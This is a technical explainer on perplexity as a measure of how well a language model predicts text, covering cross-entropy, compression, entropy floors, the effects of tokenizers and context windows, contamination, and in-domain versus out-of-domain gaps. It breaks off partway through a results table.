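# Perplexity as a measure of predictive fit, and its limits for judging how language models generalise across domains

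## What perplexity measures

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. To compute perplexity, an evaluator runs the model on text it was not trained on, records the probability it gave each word that actually followed, and combines those probabilities into one number. Lower is better, and 1 is a perfect score. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s. Developers of large language models now use it to monitor training, choose between designs, and see how well a model trained on one kind of writing predicts another.

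That last use is the difficult one, because perplexity depends on the text as well as on the model. Some texts are less predictable than others for any predictor, and an unpredictable text raises perplexity just as a weak model does.

### Next-token prediction

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's (2026) textbook on language processing, begins with an unfinished sentence: "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ..." Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". A language model quantifies such expectations by assigning a probability to every item in its vocabulary, given any preceding text. These probabilities add up to 1.

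The items are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A separate procedure, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. It can break an unfamiliar name into known pieces as small as single letters, so a modern model can give any word a nonzero probability.

Large language models learn to make this prediction from enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens that really came next get more probability. A model could score well on its training text by memorising it, so evaluators use held-out text, which the developers kept out of training. Jurafsky and Martin recommend separate texts for training, for the many checks made during development, and for a final test run once or a very few times. A developer who keeps looking at the test set will start choosing changes that happen to suit it. A worse problem is contamination,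 where test sentences get into the training data. The model then gives those sentences inflated probabilities, and its perplexity comes out too low.

A probability for each next token also yields a probability for a whole text. The chain rule of probability makes the connection. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, and a model q,

q(x₁ … xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × q(x₃ | x₁x₂) × … × q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

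The vertical bar means "given". The model already outputs every factor on the right-hand side as it moves through the text from left to right. Some models, such as BERT, instead fill in masked words using the text on both sides. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's software library, warns that perplexity is not well defined for such models.

### Log loss, cross-entropy and perplexity

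Of two models, the one that gives a held-out text the higher probability predicts it better. But raw probabilities are awkward to work with because they shrink as the text gets longer, however good the model. A text of 1,000 tokens, each predicted with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length.

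The log loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

log loss on token i = −log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit of loss is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.25 gives 2, and 0.125 gives 3. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning papers mostly give losses in nats.

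The cross-entropy of the model on the text is the average log loss per token, and perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy L = (sum of the log losses) / n

perplexity = e^L if L is in nats, or 2^L if L is in bits

Both versions give the same perplexity. Exponentiating removes the logarithm, so perplexity equals the probability the model assigns to the whole text, raised to the power −1/n, or equivalently the geometric mean of 1/q over the tokens.

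Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Token | Probability | Log loss (bits) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.66 | 1.15 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), about 3.16. Exponentiating the average loss gives the same value, whether in bits (2^1.66) or nats (e^1.15). The third token accounts for half of the total loss.

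Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that used only the overall frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. The one that also used the preceding word had a perplexity of 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109.

Cross-entropy is also the quantity that training minimises, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Perplexity is therefore the training objective measured on fresh text and put on an exponential scale. The change of scale preserves rankings but alters how large a difference looks. Reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats lowers perplexity from 7.4 to 6.7, and a reduction of 0.1 nats lowers any perplexity by about a tenth.

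### The "equally likely choices" reading

A model that gave probability 0.25 to every correct token would have a perplexity of exactly 4, the same as someone predicting the rolls of a fair four-sided die. This is why people often describe perplexity as the effective number of choices the model faces at each step.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea with a toy language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Three words are still possible at every step, but they are no longer equally likely, so the effective number of choices is smaller. Perplexity can't be read as an effective number of choices for the text "blue blue blue blue red", where the same model's perplexity is about 6.6, more than the number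 of words in the language. The model's probabilities are badly wrong for this text, and perplexity increases with that error as well as with the model's uncertainty.

Even where perplexity can be read as a number of choices, that number is an average. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks and explainers on language models, advises treating this reading only as an intuition, because the spread of plausible tokens varies widely from one position to the next. In the four-token example, the perplexity is 3.16, but the individual positions correspond to 2, 4, 10 and 1.25 choices. The reciprocal of perplexity also doesn't give the rate of correct guesses. If two outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model assigns them those probabilities, its expected cross-entropy gives a perplexity of about 1.38. The reciprocal is 0.72, but always guessing the likelier outcome is right 90% of the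 time.

### Bounds, zeros and honest probabilities

The lowest possible perplexity is 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a perplexity of V, which for a vocabulary of 100,000 is equivalent to 16.6 bits per token. This is a useful baseline for a model that has learned nothing, but a model that is confident and wrong can have an even higher perplexity, as in the three-word language.

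Perplexity has no upper limit. If a model gives probability zero to a token that occurs, the log loss is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the whole text, however well the model predicted the rest. This was a constant problem for early models that estimated probabilities by counting. A training text might contain "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers", and a pure counting model would give the phrase probability zero. Smoothing fixed this by moving a little probability from sequences the model had counted to those it had not. Neural networks normally give every token some positive probability, though rounding inside the computer can still produce a zero. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) assumes the usual safeguard, a tiny minimum probability for every token.

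Such a safeguard keeps the score finite, but a single token can still affect it strongly. If the model in the four-token example had given the last token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.8, the perplexity would have risen from 3.16 to about 30. In a text of many thousands of tokens, one such miss would barely change the perplexity.

This severity is justified because a forecaster cannot improve its expected log loss by misstating its probabilities. Suppose that at some point in a text, token A follows 70% of the time and token B 30%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits. A model that gives A 90% has an expected loss of 1.10 bits, because its loss is much larger in the 30% of cases where B occurs. A model that gives each token 50% has an expected loss of 1.00 bits. A cruder rule that scored a model by the probability it gave to the token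 that occurred would reward exaggeration, since the true probabilities would score 0.58 on average and giving A 100% would score 0.70.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if the true probabilities, and only those, get the best expected score. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, a result that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. This result describes the incentive that the rule creates. Evaluators have to check separately whether a particular model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

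### The link with data compression

Log loss in bits is the length of a file compressed by arithmetic coding. The sender and the receiver each have the same model. They start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among all possible first tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. In the four-token example, the width shrinks from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.125, 0.0125 and finally 0.01. The final width is the probability of the whole text.

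The sender transmits a binary number that lies inside the final slice. A slice of width 0.01 needs about −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits, plus at most a couple more because a message has a whole number of bits. The receiver divides the interval in the same way, finds which slice contains the number at each stage, and so recovers every token. The 6.64 bits are the sum of the four log losses in the table. On a long text the extra bits at the end are negligible, so the compressed length is practically equal to the total log loss. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, uses the same formula. Dividing the compressed length by the original file's size in bytes gives bits per byte, which does not depend on how a tokenizer split the text.

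Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their size. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3%. The comparison favours the model because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the text was not cleanly held out. The 8.3% figure also leaves out the model itself, which the receiver needs to decompress the text. Counting its parameters makes the package about 140 times as large as the original text. Neither point undermines the equivalence between prediction and compression, which also works in reverse. The researchers turned gzip into a predictor by measuring how much its output grew with each possible next symbol and giving higher probabilities to symbols that added less.

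### Entropy floor and excess loss

Compression has a limit, and so does prediction. A sentence that begins "The capital of France is" leaves little doubt about the next word. One that begins "My sister's phone number is" leaves a great deal, and a better model would not remove it. Let p stand for the true probabilities with which a source of text produces each next token, and q for the model's probabilities. The expected log loss at one position is the sum, over all possible tokens, of p × log(1/q). Since 1/q is the same as (1/p) × (p/q), the logarithm splits in two:

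Σ p log(1/q) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right, which depends only on p, is the entropy of the source. This is the entropy floor, the lowest cross-entropy any predictor could reach. The last term is the excess loss, the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds that floor. In information theory, it is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the source.

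The excess can never be negative. For any positive number z, the natural logarithm of z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting q/p in place of z gives

Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

where the sums run over the tokens that can actually occur. The left side is minus the excess loss in nats, so the excess is zero or more, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the true ones throughout. The earlier forecasts for tokens A and B fit the formula. The honest forecaster's 0.88 bits were the floor, and the exaggerator's 1.10 bits were the same floor plus an excess of 0.22. Averaging over all positions carries the result over to whole texts.

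*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the floor as strictly a property of the data, and the loss falls towards it as training succeeds. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), developers who add parameters and training data shrink the excess but do not change the floor.

Random data is a rare case where the lowest possible loss is known. Random bits cannot be compressed, so the minimum is 8 bits per byte. Delétang and colleagues included such data as a control. Chinchilla 70B encoded it at 100.8% of its original size, an excess of about 0.06 bits per byte. A small model trained only on Wikipedia text encoded it at 224%, an excess of nearly 10 bits per byte. The minimum was the same for both models, so the whole difference between them was excess loss.

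Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity for ordinary writing, so comparing a model's perplexity on two texts can be misleading. A model might capture text A well and miss many of the regularities in text B, yet have a higher perplexity on A because A is inherently much harder to predict.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy floor (bits per token) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Excess loss (bits per token) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
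| Cross-entropy (bits per token) | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Perplexity | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The model has a lower perplexity on text B than on text A, even though it models B worse. A perfect model would have a perplexity of 4 on A and 2 on B, so this model's perplexity is 23% above the best possible score on A and 74% above it on B. An evaluator, who sees only the bottom two rows, could wrongly conclude that the model "understands" B better than A.

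This problem does not arise when two models are compared on the same text, split into the same tokens. The floor is then the same for both, so subtracting one cross-entropy from the other leaves only the difference between their excess losses.

Researchers have tried to estimate the floor by extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that, as computing power grows, the loss in each domain falls along a smooth curve towards a constant that differs between domains. If the curve continues to hold with unlimited data and computing power, the constant estimates the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss approximates the KL divergence. This is a large assumption, because the estimate depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the measured points.

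### Origins in Shannon's guessing game and speech recognition

The first serious attempt to measure the floor for English used people instead of computers. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon reasoned that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics. He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, giving the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 (69%) correctly, and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon pointed out that a record showing only the letters the subject missed contains as much information as the full passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could restore the rest. This is the original form of the compression argument, with the twin in place of the receiver's copy of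 the model.

In a further experiment, the subject kept guessing until he found the right letter, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. He used these counts to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English. When the subject knew the preceding 100 characters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.76 bits for 27 equally likely symbols. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and observed that subjects generally scored somewhat worse on newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry than on ordinary literary English.

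Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models. A model's average log loss is never below the entropy, so each result is an upper bound. At 100 characters of context, the models' losses lay within Shannon's range. They kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, and on web text they had still not levelled off. The entropy of English is therefore lower than short contexts suggest, and it depends on how much preceding text the predictor may use. The models' loss per character was considerably higher on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. As with texts A and B, the researchers could not tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models' training had prepared them less well for it.

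The term "perplexity" comes from speech recognition, where engineers wanted to measure how hard a task was. Recognition is easier when the task's grammar allows few words at each point. Jelinek and colleagues argued in 1977 that vocabulary size and branching factor, the number of words that may follow at each step, were both poor guides to difficulty. They proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice", while conceding that it also had weaknesses. Two of the tasks they compared had vocabularies of 1,000 and 1,011 words, but their perplexities per word were 21.11 and 6.41. A third task had only 250 words but a perplexity of 7.74, so by this measure it was harder than the 1,011-word task.

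Jelinek's group took a high perplexity to mean that the task was hard, whereas developers today usually take it to mean that the model fits the text poorly. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so an evaluator can compare tasks by holding the model fixed, or compare models by holding the test text fixed.

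## Making two perplexity scores comparable

Two models' perplexities may not be comparable even when measured on the same text. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, how much preceding text the model can use, how the scores are averaged, whether test text leaked into the training data, and what further training the model had after pretraining. Some of these affect perplexity more than doubling the model's size does.

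### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Suppose an evaluator scores two models on the same 1,000-byte passage. In English text, a byte usually holds one letter, space or punctuation mark. Model A's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens. Model B's tokenizer has longer tokens and splits it into 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
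| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Total log loss (nats) | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

B predicted the passage better, even though A has a much lower perplexity. Total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave the whole passage, and B's total is 20 nats lower, so B gave the passage a probability e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as high as A did. B's perplexity is higher because its tokens average 5 bytes, compared with 4 for A's, and a longer piece of text is harder to predict in one step.

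The remedy is to compare the models in bits per byte:

bits per byte = total log loss in nats / (ln 2 × bytes) = (tokens / bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

The second form converts a published perplexity into bits per byte if the publication also gives the token and byte counts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the widely used evaluation program lm-eval, also lists perplexity per word, which divides by the number of words. Bits per byte remains the usual choice, and *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to compare models with different tokenizers on 18,523 held-out documents.

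Ordinary perplexity tends to make models look better when their tokenizers split text finely. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports a test with 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Models with smaller vocabularies ranked better on perplexity, regardless of language. Text in a script that is new to the tokenizer is an extreme case. The tokenizer breaks it into very small units, down to single bytes, and the large number of tokens lowers the average loss per token even though the model does not know the language.

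Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this. They considered a model that has learned nothing and gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its loss is log₂V bits per token, so

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log₂V

A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the text needs fewer of them, but each token takes more bits to encode, and these two changes do not cancel. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, the untrained model scores 8 bits per byte. On English web text, the score fell to 3.24 at a vocabulary of about 24,000 and rose again to 3.93 at about a million. The score was lowest at a vocabulary of 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian. An untrained model can score so far below 8 because its tokenizer already reflects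 the statistics of the language. Developers build vocabularies by turning frequent strings into single tokens, so even a uniform guess over the vocabulary gives ordinary text a higher probability than random bytes.

No alternative measure can avoid the problem entirely. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a measure cannot meet all of these requirements at once:

- The true probabilities get the best expected score.
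- Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score.
- Untrained models tie, whatever their tokenizers.

Two untrained models with different tokenizers give different probabilities to the same text. If a source produces text that follows one model's probabilities exactly, that model must score better on it than the other. Bits per byte therefore does not guarantee that untrained models get equal scores.

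Bits per byte correctly shows that model B gave the passage a higher probability than model A. But some of B's advantage may come from its tokenizer, and bits per byte cannot separate that part from what the model learned in training. To isolate the model, an evaluator has to use the same tokenizer for both. For this reason *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of perplexity across 546 domains, recommends a fixed vocabulary and treats bits per byte as a partial correction. The tokenizer also matters for the perplexity curve that OpenAI published in 2026, which a later section discusses.

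Another proposal is the unigram-normalised loss, which is the model's loss per token minus the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to study vocabulary size, and supported it by reporting a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo traced that correlation to model size, since larger models do better on both measures. After they removed the differences between sizes, the correlation was 0.057, and a different vocabulary scored best on each measure.

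A smaller error arises because a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. A tokenizer might always split "raining" into "rain" and "ing", but the model also gives some probability to "ra", "in", "ing". The usual score counts only the tokenizer's own split, so it slightly understates the probability of the text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that these probabilities can sum to less than 1 over all possible texts. The effect on perplexity is normally tiny. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which counting other splits made a negligible difference on text like the training data and lowered perplexity by 0.9% to 1.9% on unfamiliar text such as scientific preprints. A very small perplexity gap between domains could therefore come partly from this error.

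Bits per byte is also unsuitable for comparing languages. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one, so the same total loss is spread over more bytes in Khmer and the score looks better. In the ten-language test, languages that needed more bytes for the same content tended to have lower bits per byte (a rank correlation of −0.94). *Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total log loss on translations of the same sentences, without dividing by any length. That total had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. The method needs good translations, which rules out most ordinary test sets.

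### Context windows and document boundaries

A token is easier to predict when the model has more of the text before it. Every model has a maximum input length, its context window, and an evaluator has to divide any longer document. The simplest method is to cut it into separate chunks. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a document of 4,500 tokens becomes two chunks of 2,048 and one of 404. The model then predicts the first tokens of the second chunk with almost no context, although 2,048 tokens precede them in the document.

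Overlapping windows reduce this problem. The evaluator moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, the stride, and scores only the tokens that are new to each window, using the rest as context. With a window of 1,024 and a stride of 512, every token after the first window has at least 512 tokens of context. In a Hugging Face demonstration, GPT-2 Large's perplexity on the same Wikipedia articles fell by 15%, from 19.44 with separate chunks to 16.44 with a stride of 512.

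Halving the stride roughly doubles the number of times the model has to run. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, lm-eval uses separate chunks to limit computation and keep scores standardised. The disadvantage of separate chunks shrinks as context windows grow, because fewer tokens then fall near the beginning of a chunk.

In *Rethinking Perplexity*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how input length affects the perplexity of five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens of web text from the C4 collection. They scored each input once as a whole, so the model could use everything before each token, and once in windows of 1,024 tokens, averaging the results.

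| Model | Windows of 1,024 | Whole input, 1,024 | Whole input, 2,048 | Whole input, 4,096 | Whole input, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.97 | 13.81 | 12.94 | 12.08 | 11.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.71 | 15.73 | 14.65 | 13.89 | 12.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.05 | 13.07 | 12.23 | 11.22 | 10.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.12 | 10.17 | 9.55 | 8.83 | 8.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.09 | 10.06 | 9.44 | 8.71 | 8.05 |

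Increasing the input from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens lowered the whole-input perplexity of every model by 18% to 21%, while the windowed score stayed the same. With 8,192 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a perplexity of 10.31, close to the 10.06 of a Qwen model more than ten times its size with 1,024 tokens. A reader who saw only those two numbers might think the models were about equally good. Oddly, the larger of the two Llama models has the higher perplexity at every length. Cheng and colleagues do not explain this, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the effect of length holds for every model.

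The effect is stronger at short lengths. Enlarging the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens cut perplexity by 57% to 62%. A longer input can also mask the damage from compression, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. One 4-bit version of the smaller Llama model had a perplexity of 16.4 with 1,024 tokens and 13.8 with 8,192, the same score as the uncompressed model had with 1,024.

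Cheng and colleagues call these differences a bias, but much of the improvement is genuine, because estimates of the entropy of English also keep falling as the context grows to thousands of characters. Perplexity at 1,024 tokens measures something different from perplexity at 8,192 tokens, and either is a fair basis for comparing models if the evaluator uses the same length for all of them. The term "sliding window" can refer to different procedures. Cheng and colleagues use it for windowed scoring that raised perplexity on long inputs, while Hugging Face uses it for a method that lowers perplexity.

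Evaluators must also choose whether to score each document separately or join documents end to end until they fill the window, as developers usually do in training. Joining documents gives the model extra context, but from unrelated text. Magnusson and colleagues compared the methods on C4 with Pythia 1.4B, an open model, using samples of 4 to 40 million tokens. Average perplexity stayed between 16.14 and 16.19 with separate documents, but ranged from 14.68 to 20.07 with joined ones. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the comparison may exaggerate the instability because they reshuffled the joined documents for each sample size but kept the same shuffles for the separate ones.

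Short documents get higher perplexities when each document is scored separately. In the same benchmark, brief posts from the social network Gab had higher perplexities than long discussion threads from the message board 4chan. Magnusson and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to document length, and think it is weak evidence of how well the models fit each site's language.

### Pooled and per-domain averages

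The usual perplexity of a test set weights every token equally, so a 100,000-token book counts 500 times as much as a 200-token post. If 90% of the test tokens come from web pages, web pages get 90% of the weight. An evaluator can instead average within each document first, and then across documents, so that the book and the post count equally. Averaging by domain in the same way gives each domain equal weight.

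| | Share of tokens | Model C (nats per token) | Model D (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 90% | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Court judgments | 5% | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| Poetry | 5% | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Pooled over tokens | | 2.10 | 2.105 |
| Equal weight for each domain | | 2.67 | 2.42 |

The pooled perplexities are 8.17 for C and 8.21 for D, so C appears very slightly better. Weighting each domain equally gives 14.4 for C and 11.2 for D, so D is clearly better. D's large advantage on judgments and poetry almost disappears from the pooled score because web pages supply nine-tenths of the tokens. The pooled score is reasonable for measuring how well a model predicts this particular mixture, and the equal-weight score for measuring how well it does across the three domains.

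Averaging the three perplexities instead of the losses gives a third result, 17.6 for C and 12.3 for D. It gives extra weight to the domains with the highest perplexity, because perplexity grows exponentially with loss. Paloma's per-domain averages, which the next section covers, are averages of this kind.

The tokenizer can change how much each source counts in a pooled average. If one tokenizer splits program code into many more tokens than another does, code gets more weight. Weighting by bytes keeps each source's share fixed, but the score still depends on which sources the evaluator chose and how much text came from each. For example, the scores in *Byte Language Models* would change with a different mixture of the web pages, books, Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles, code and other text that make up its 18,523 documents.

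The best solution is to publish the cross-entropy loss for each domain. A reader can then calculate the perplexity for any mixture of those domains by multiplying each loss by the domain's share of the tokens, adding the results and taking the exponential.

### Contamination

Test text that leaked into the training data lowers perplexity if the model has memorised it. If a model has memorised a fraction of the test tokens so well that their loss is almost zero, and those tokens were otherwise of average difficulty, its cross-entropy falls by the same fraction. Memorising 5% of the test tokens this way would lower model D's pooled loss from 2.105 to 2.00 nats, and its perplexity from 8.2 to 7.4. Much smaller leaks can change a close ranking. D would overtake C on the pooled score if it had memorised one test token in 400.

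The direct check is to search the training data for the test text. Searching for whole documents misses test passages quoted in other articles, and searching for very short strings finds many coincidental matches, so evaluators look for matches of intermediate length. The developers of GPT-3 looked for shared runs of 13 words, and Magnusson and colleagues remove any training document that shares a reasonably long paragraph with the test set. Exact matching can still miss a lightly edited copy. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that near-duplicates in the training data lowered a model's perplexity on the matching test documents by several points, compared with a model trained without them.

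Outside evaluators can't run this search when a developer keeps the training data private, but they can test the model on text written after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. To compare models, they need text later than every model's cutoff, so the test set goes out of date as new models appear. Text dated after the cutoff can still overlap with the training data, because a new web page may reproduce an old article and a developer may add recent data in later training. New text also contains new names and events, which can raise the loss of any model that wasn't trained on them. A higher perplexity on recent text than on older text is therefore weak evidence that the older text had leaked into the training data.

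### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training instead increases the probability of the kind of answer a helpful assistant would give, and the model usually becomes worse at predicting the wider range of things people write.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, measured how perplexity differs between base and post-trained models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. They calculated perplexity per word so they could compare model families with different tokenizers. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 had a perplexity of 9.86, and its chat version had 13.91. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the figures were 9.80 for the base model and 12.76 for the post-trained one. In both families, moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters lowered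 the base model's perplexity by only about 1. A comparison between the chat version of one family and the base version of another would therefore mostly reflect post-training.

The increase is an average, and post-training can improve prediction of some text. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the chat models predicted some features of dialogue and conversation better than their base versions did. The evaluator must also choose whether to give a chat model plain text or wrap the text in the conversation format used in post-training. Comparing only base models avoids these complications. The difference between a base model and its own post-trained version is still useful for measuring how far post-training has moved the model away from predicting a given kind of text.

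### What a report of perplexity should state

- The test text, including its sources, its size in bytes and when people wrote it.
- The tokenizer, the number of tokens and the unit of the loss.
- The context window, the stride and the treatment of document boundaries.
- The method of averaging, with a separate loss for each domain.
- The check for contamination and the training cutoff.
- The exact version of the model, including any post-training or compression.

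## Perplexity inside and outside the training domain

Once two scores are comparable, an evaluator can calculate the difference between a model's perplexity on text like its training data and its perplexity on other text. This difference reflects how predictable each text is as well as how well the model generalises, though many people treat it as a measure of generalisation.

### What counts as a domain

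A domain is a kind of text, such as court judgments, Python code or the posts on one online forum, with its own vocabulary, formats and subjects, and so its own probability distribution over what comes next. Text is in-domain for a model if it comes from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-domain if it comes from sources that were absent or rare in that data.

This definition does not settle where one domain ends and another begins, so evaluators mostly rely on whatever labels come with the text. For the Paloma benchmark, Magnusson and colleagues divided 16 datasets into 546 domains. Their divisions include:

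- academic papers by field of study (167 domains)
- Reddit posts by forum (100)
- code by programming language (100)
- web pages by site (99)
- Wikipedia articles by category (49)
- tweets by dialect (2), which software had inferred from users' locations and census data

Evaluators can also divide text by language, date, or register (the style suited to an occasion, such as a contract or a chat). These divisions can group the same text differently. A Reddit question about black holes belongs with physics papers by topic and with Reddit dating advice by source. Domains also differ greatly in breadth. Paloma treats the whole C4 web collection as one domain and a single Reddit forum as another.

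Perplexity can differ between sources because of how the text is formatted, even when the content is similar. Two of Paloma's datasets, Dolma and RedPajama, contain overlapping sets of academic papers. One model had a perplexity of 14 on Dolma's papers and 391,171 on RedPajama's papers from the preprint server arXiv. The RedPajama version contains large amounts of LaTeX, the typesetting code in which many scientists write, and the model had probably seen very little of it in training. The arXiv score alone could give the mistaken impression that the model knew no science.

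Whether a text is out-of-domain also depends on the model's training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish. The clearest experiments therefore use models that the researchers trained themselves.

### What an in-domain score shows

Developers usually make an in-domain validation set by holding back a random sample of the training collection. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) held back 1 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained 24 models, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens from the same collection.

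A low perplexity on such a sample shows that the model fits unseen text from the same sources, mixed in the same proportions. This is the right test for many development decisions. If two designs are trained on the same data, validation perplexity shows which one learned more from it.

In-domain perplexity gives no information about sources outside the training collection, and very little about sources that are rare within it. A model trained only on weather reports could have a very low in-domain perplexity, because weather reports are repetitive, and still predict other text badly. In-domain scores also can't rank models trained on different collections, because each model has a different validation set.

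*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) describes another weakness of a random sample. The held-out documents come from the same months as the training documents, so the training documents usually include other accounts of the events they mention. People who use the model later will write about events that the training documents don't cover.

### The domain gap

The standard way to compare in-domain and out-of-domain text has four steps.

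1. Choose a set of in-domain text and one or more sets of out-of-domain text, and check them all for contamination.
2. Score the model on each set with the same context length and the same treatment of documents, and put the results in one unit. Most papers use perplexity per token. Bits per byte is safer when the texts are in one language.
3. Subtract the in-domain cross-entropy from the out-of-domain cross-entropy. The result is the domain gap.
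4. For a ratio, divide the out-of-domain perplexity by the in-domain perplexity. With losses in nats, the ratio equals e raised to the power of the domain gap.

Lu and Liu scored their models on the FineWeb-Edu sample and 11 outside corpora. One of these models, which has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, had a perplexity of 12.17 on FineWeb-Edu and 24.48 on arXiv papers. The corresponding losses are 2.50 and 3.20 nats, so the domain gap is 0.70 nats and the perplexity ratio is 2.0.

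The table repeats this calculation for every corpus, ordered by the gap. The last two columns add a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of data from the same collection. The perplexities are Lu and Liu's, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Text | Perplexity, 1.7B model | Domain gap, 1.7B model (nats) | Perplexity, 8B model | 1.7B model's loss minus 8B model's loss (nats) |
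|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (in-domain) | 12.17 | – | 9.08 | 0.29 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 6.61 | −0.61 | 5.25 | 0.23 |
| ECHR (human rights cases) | 9.24 | −0.28 | 7.60 | 0.20 |
| DM Mathematics (maths questions) | 9.33 | −0.27 | 9.71 | −0.04 |
| XQuAD (questions in 11 languages) | 12.13 | 0.00 | 7.42 | 0.49 |
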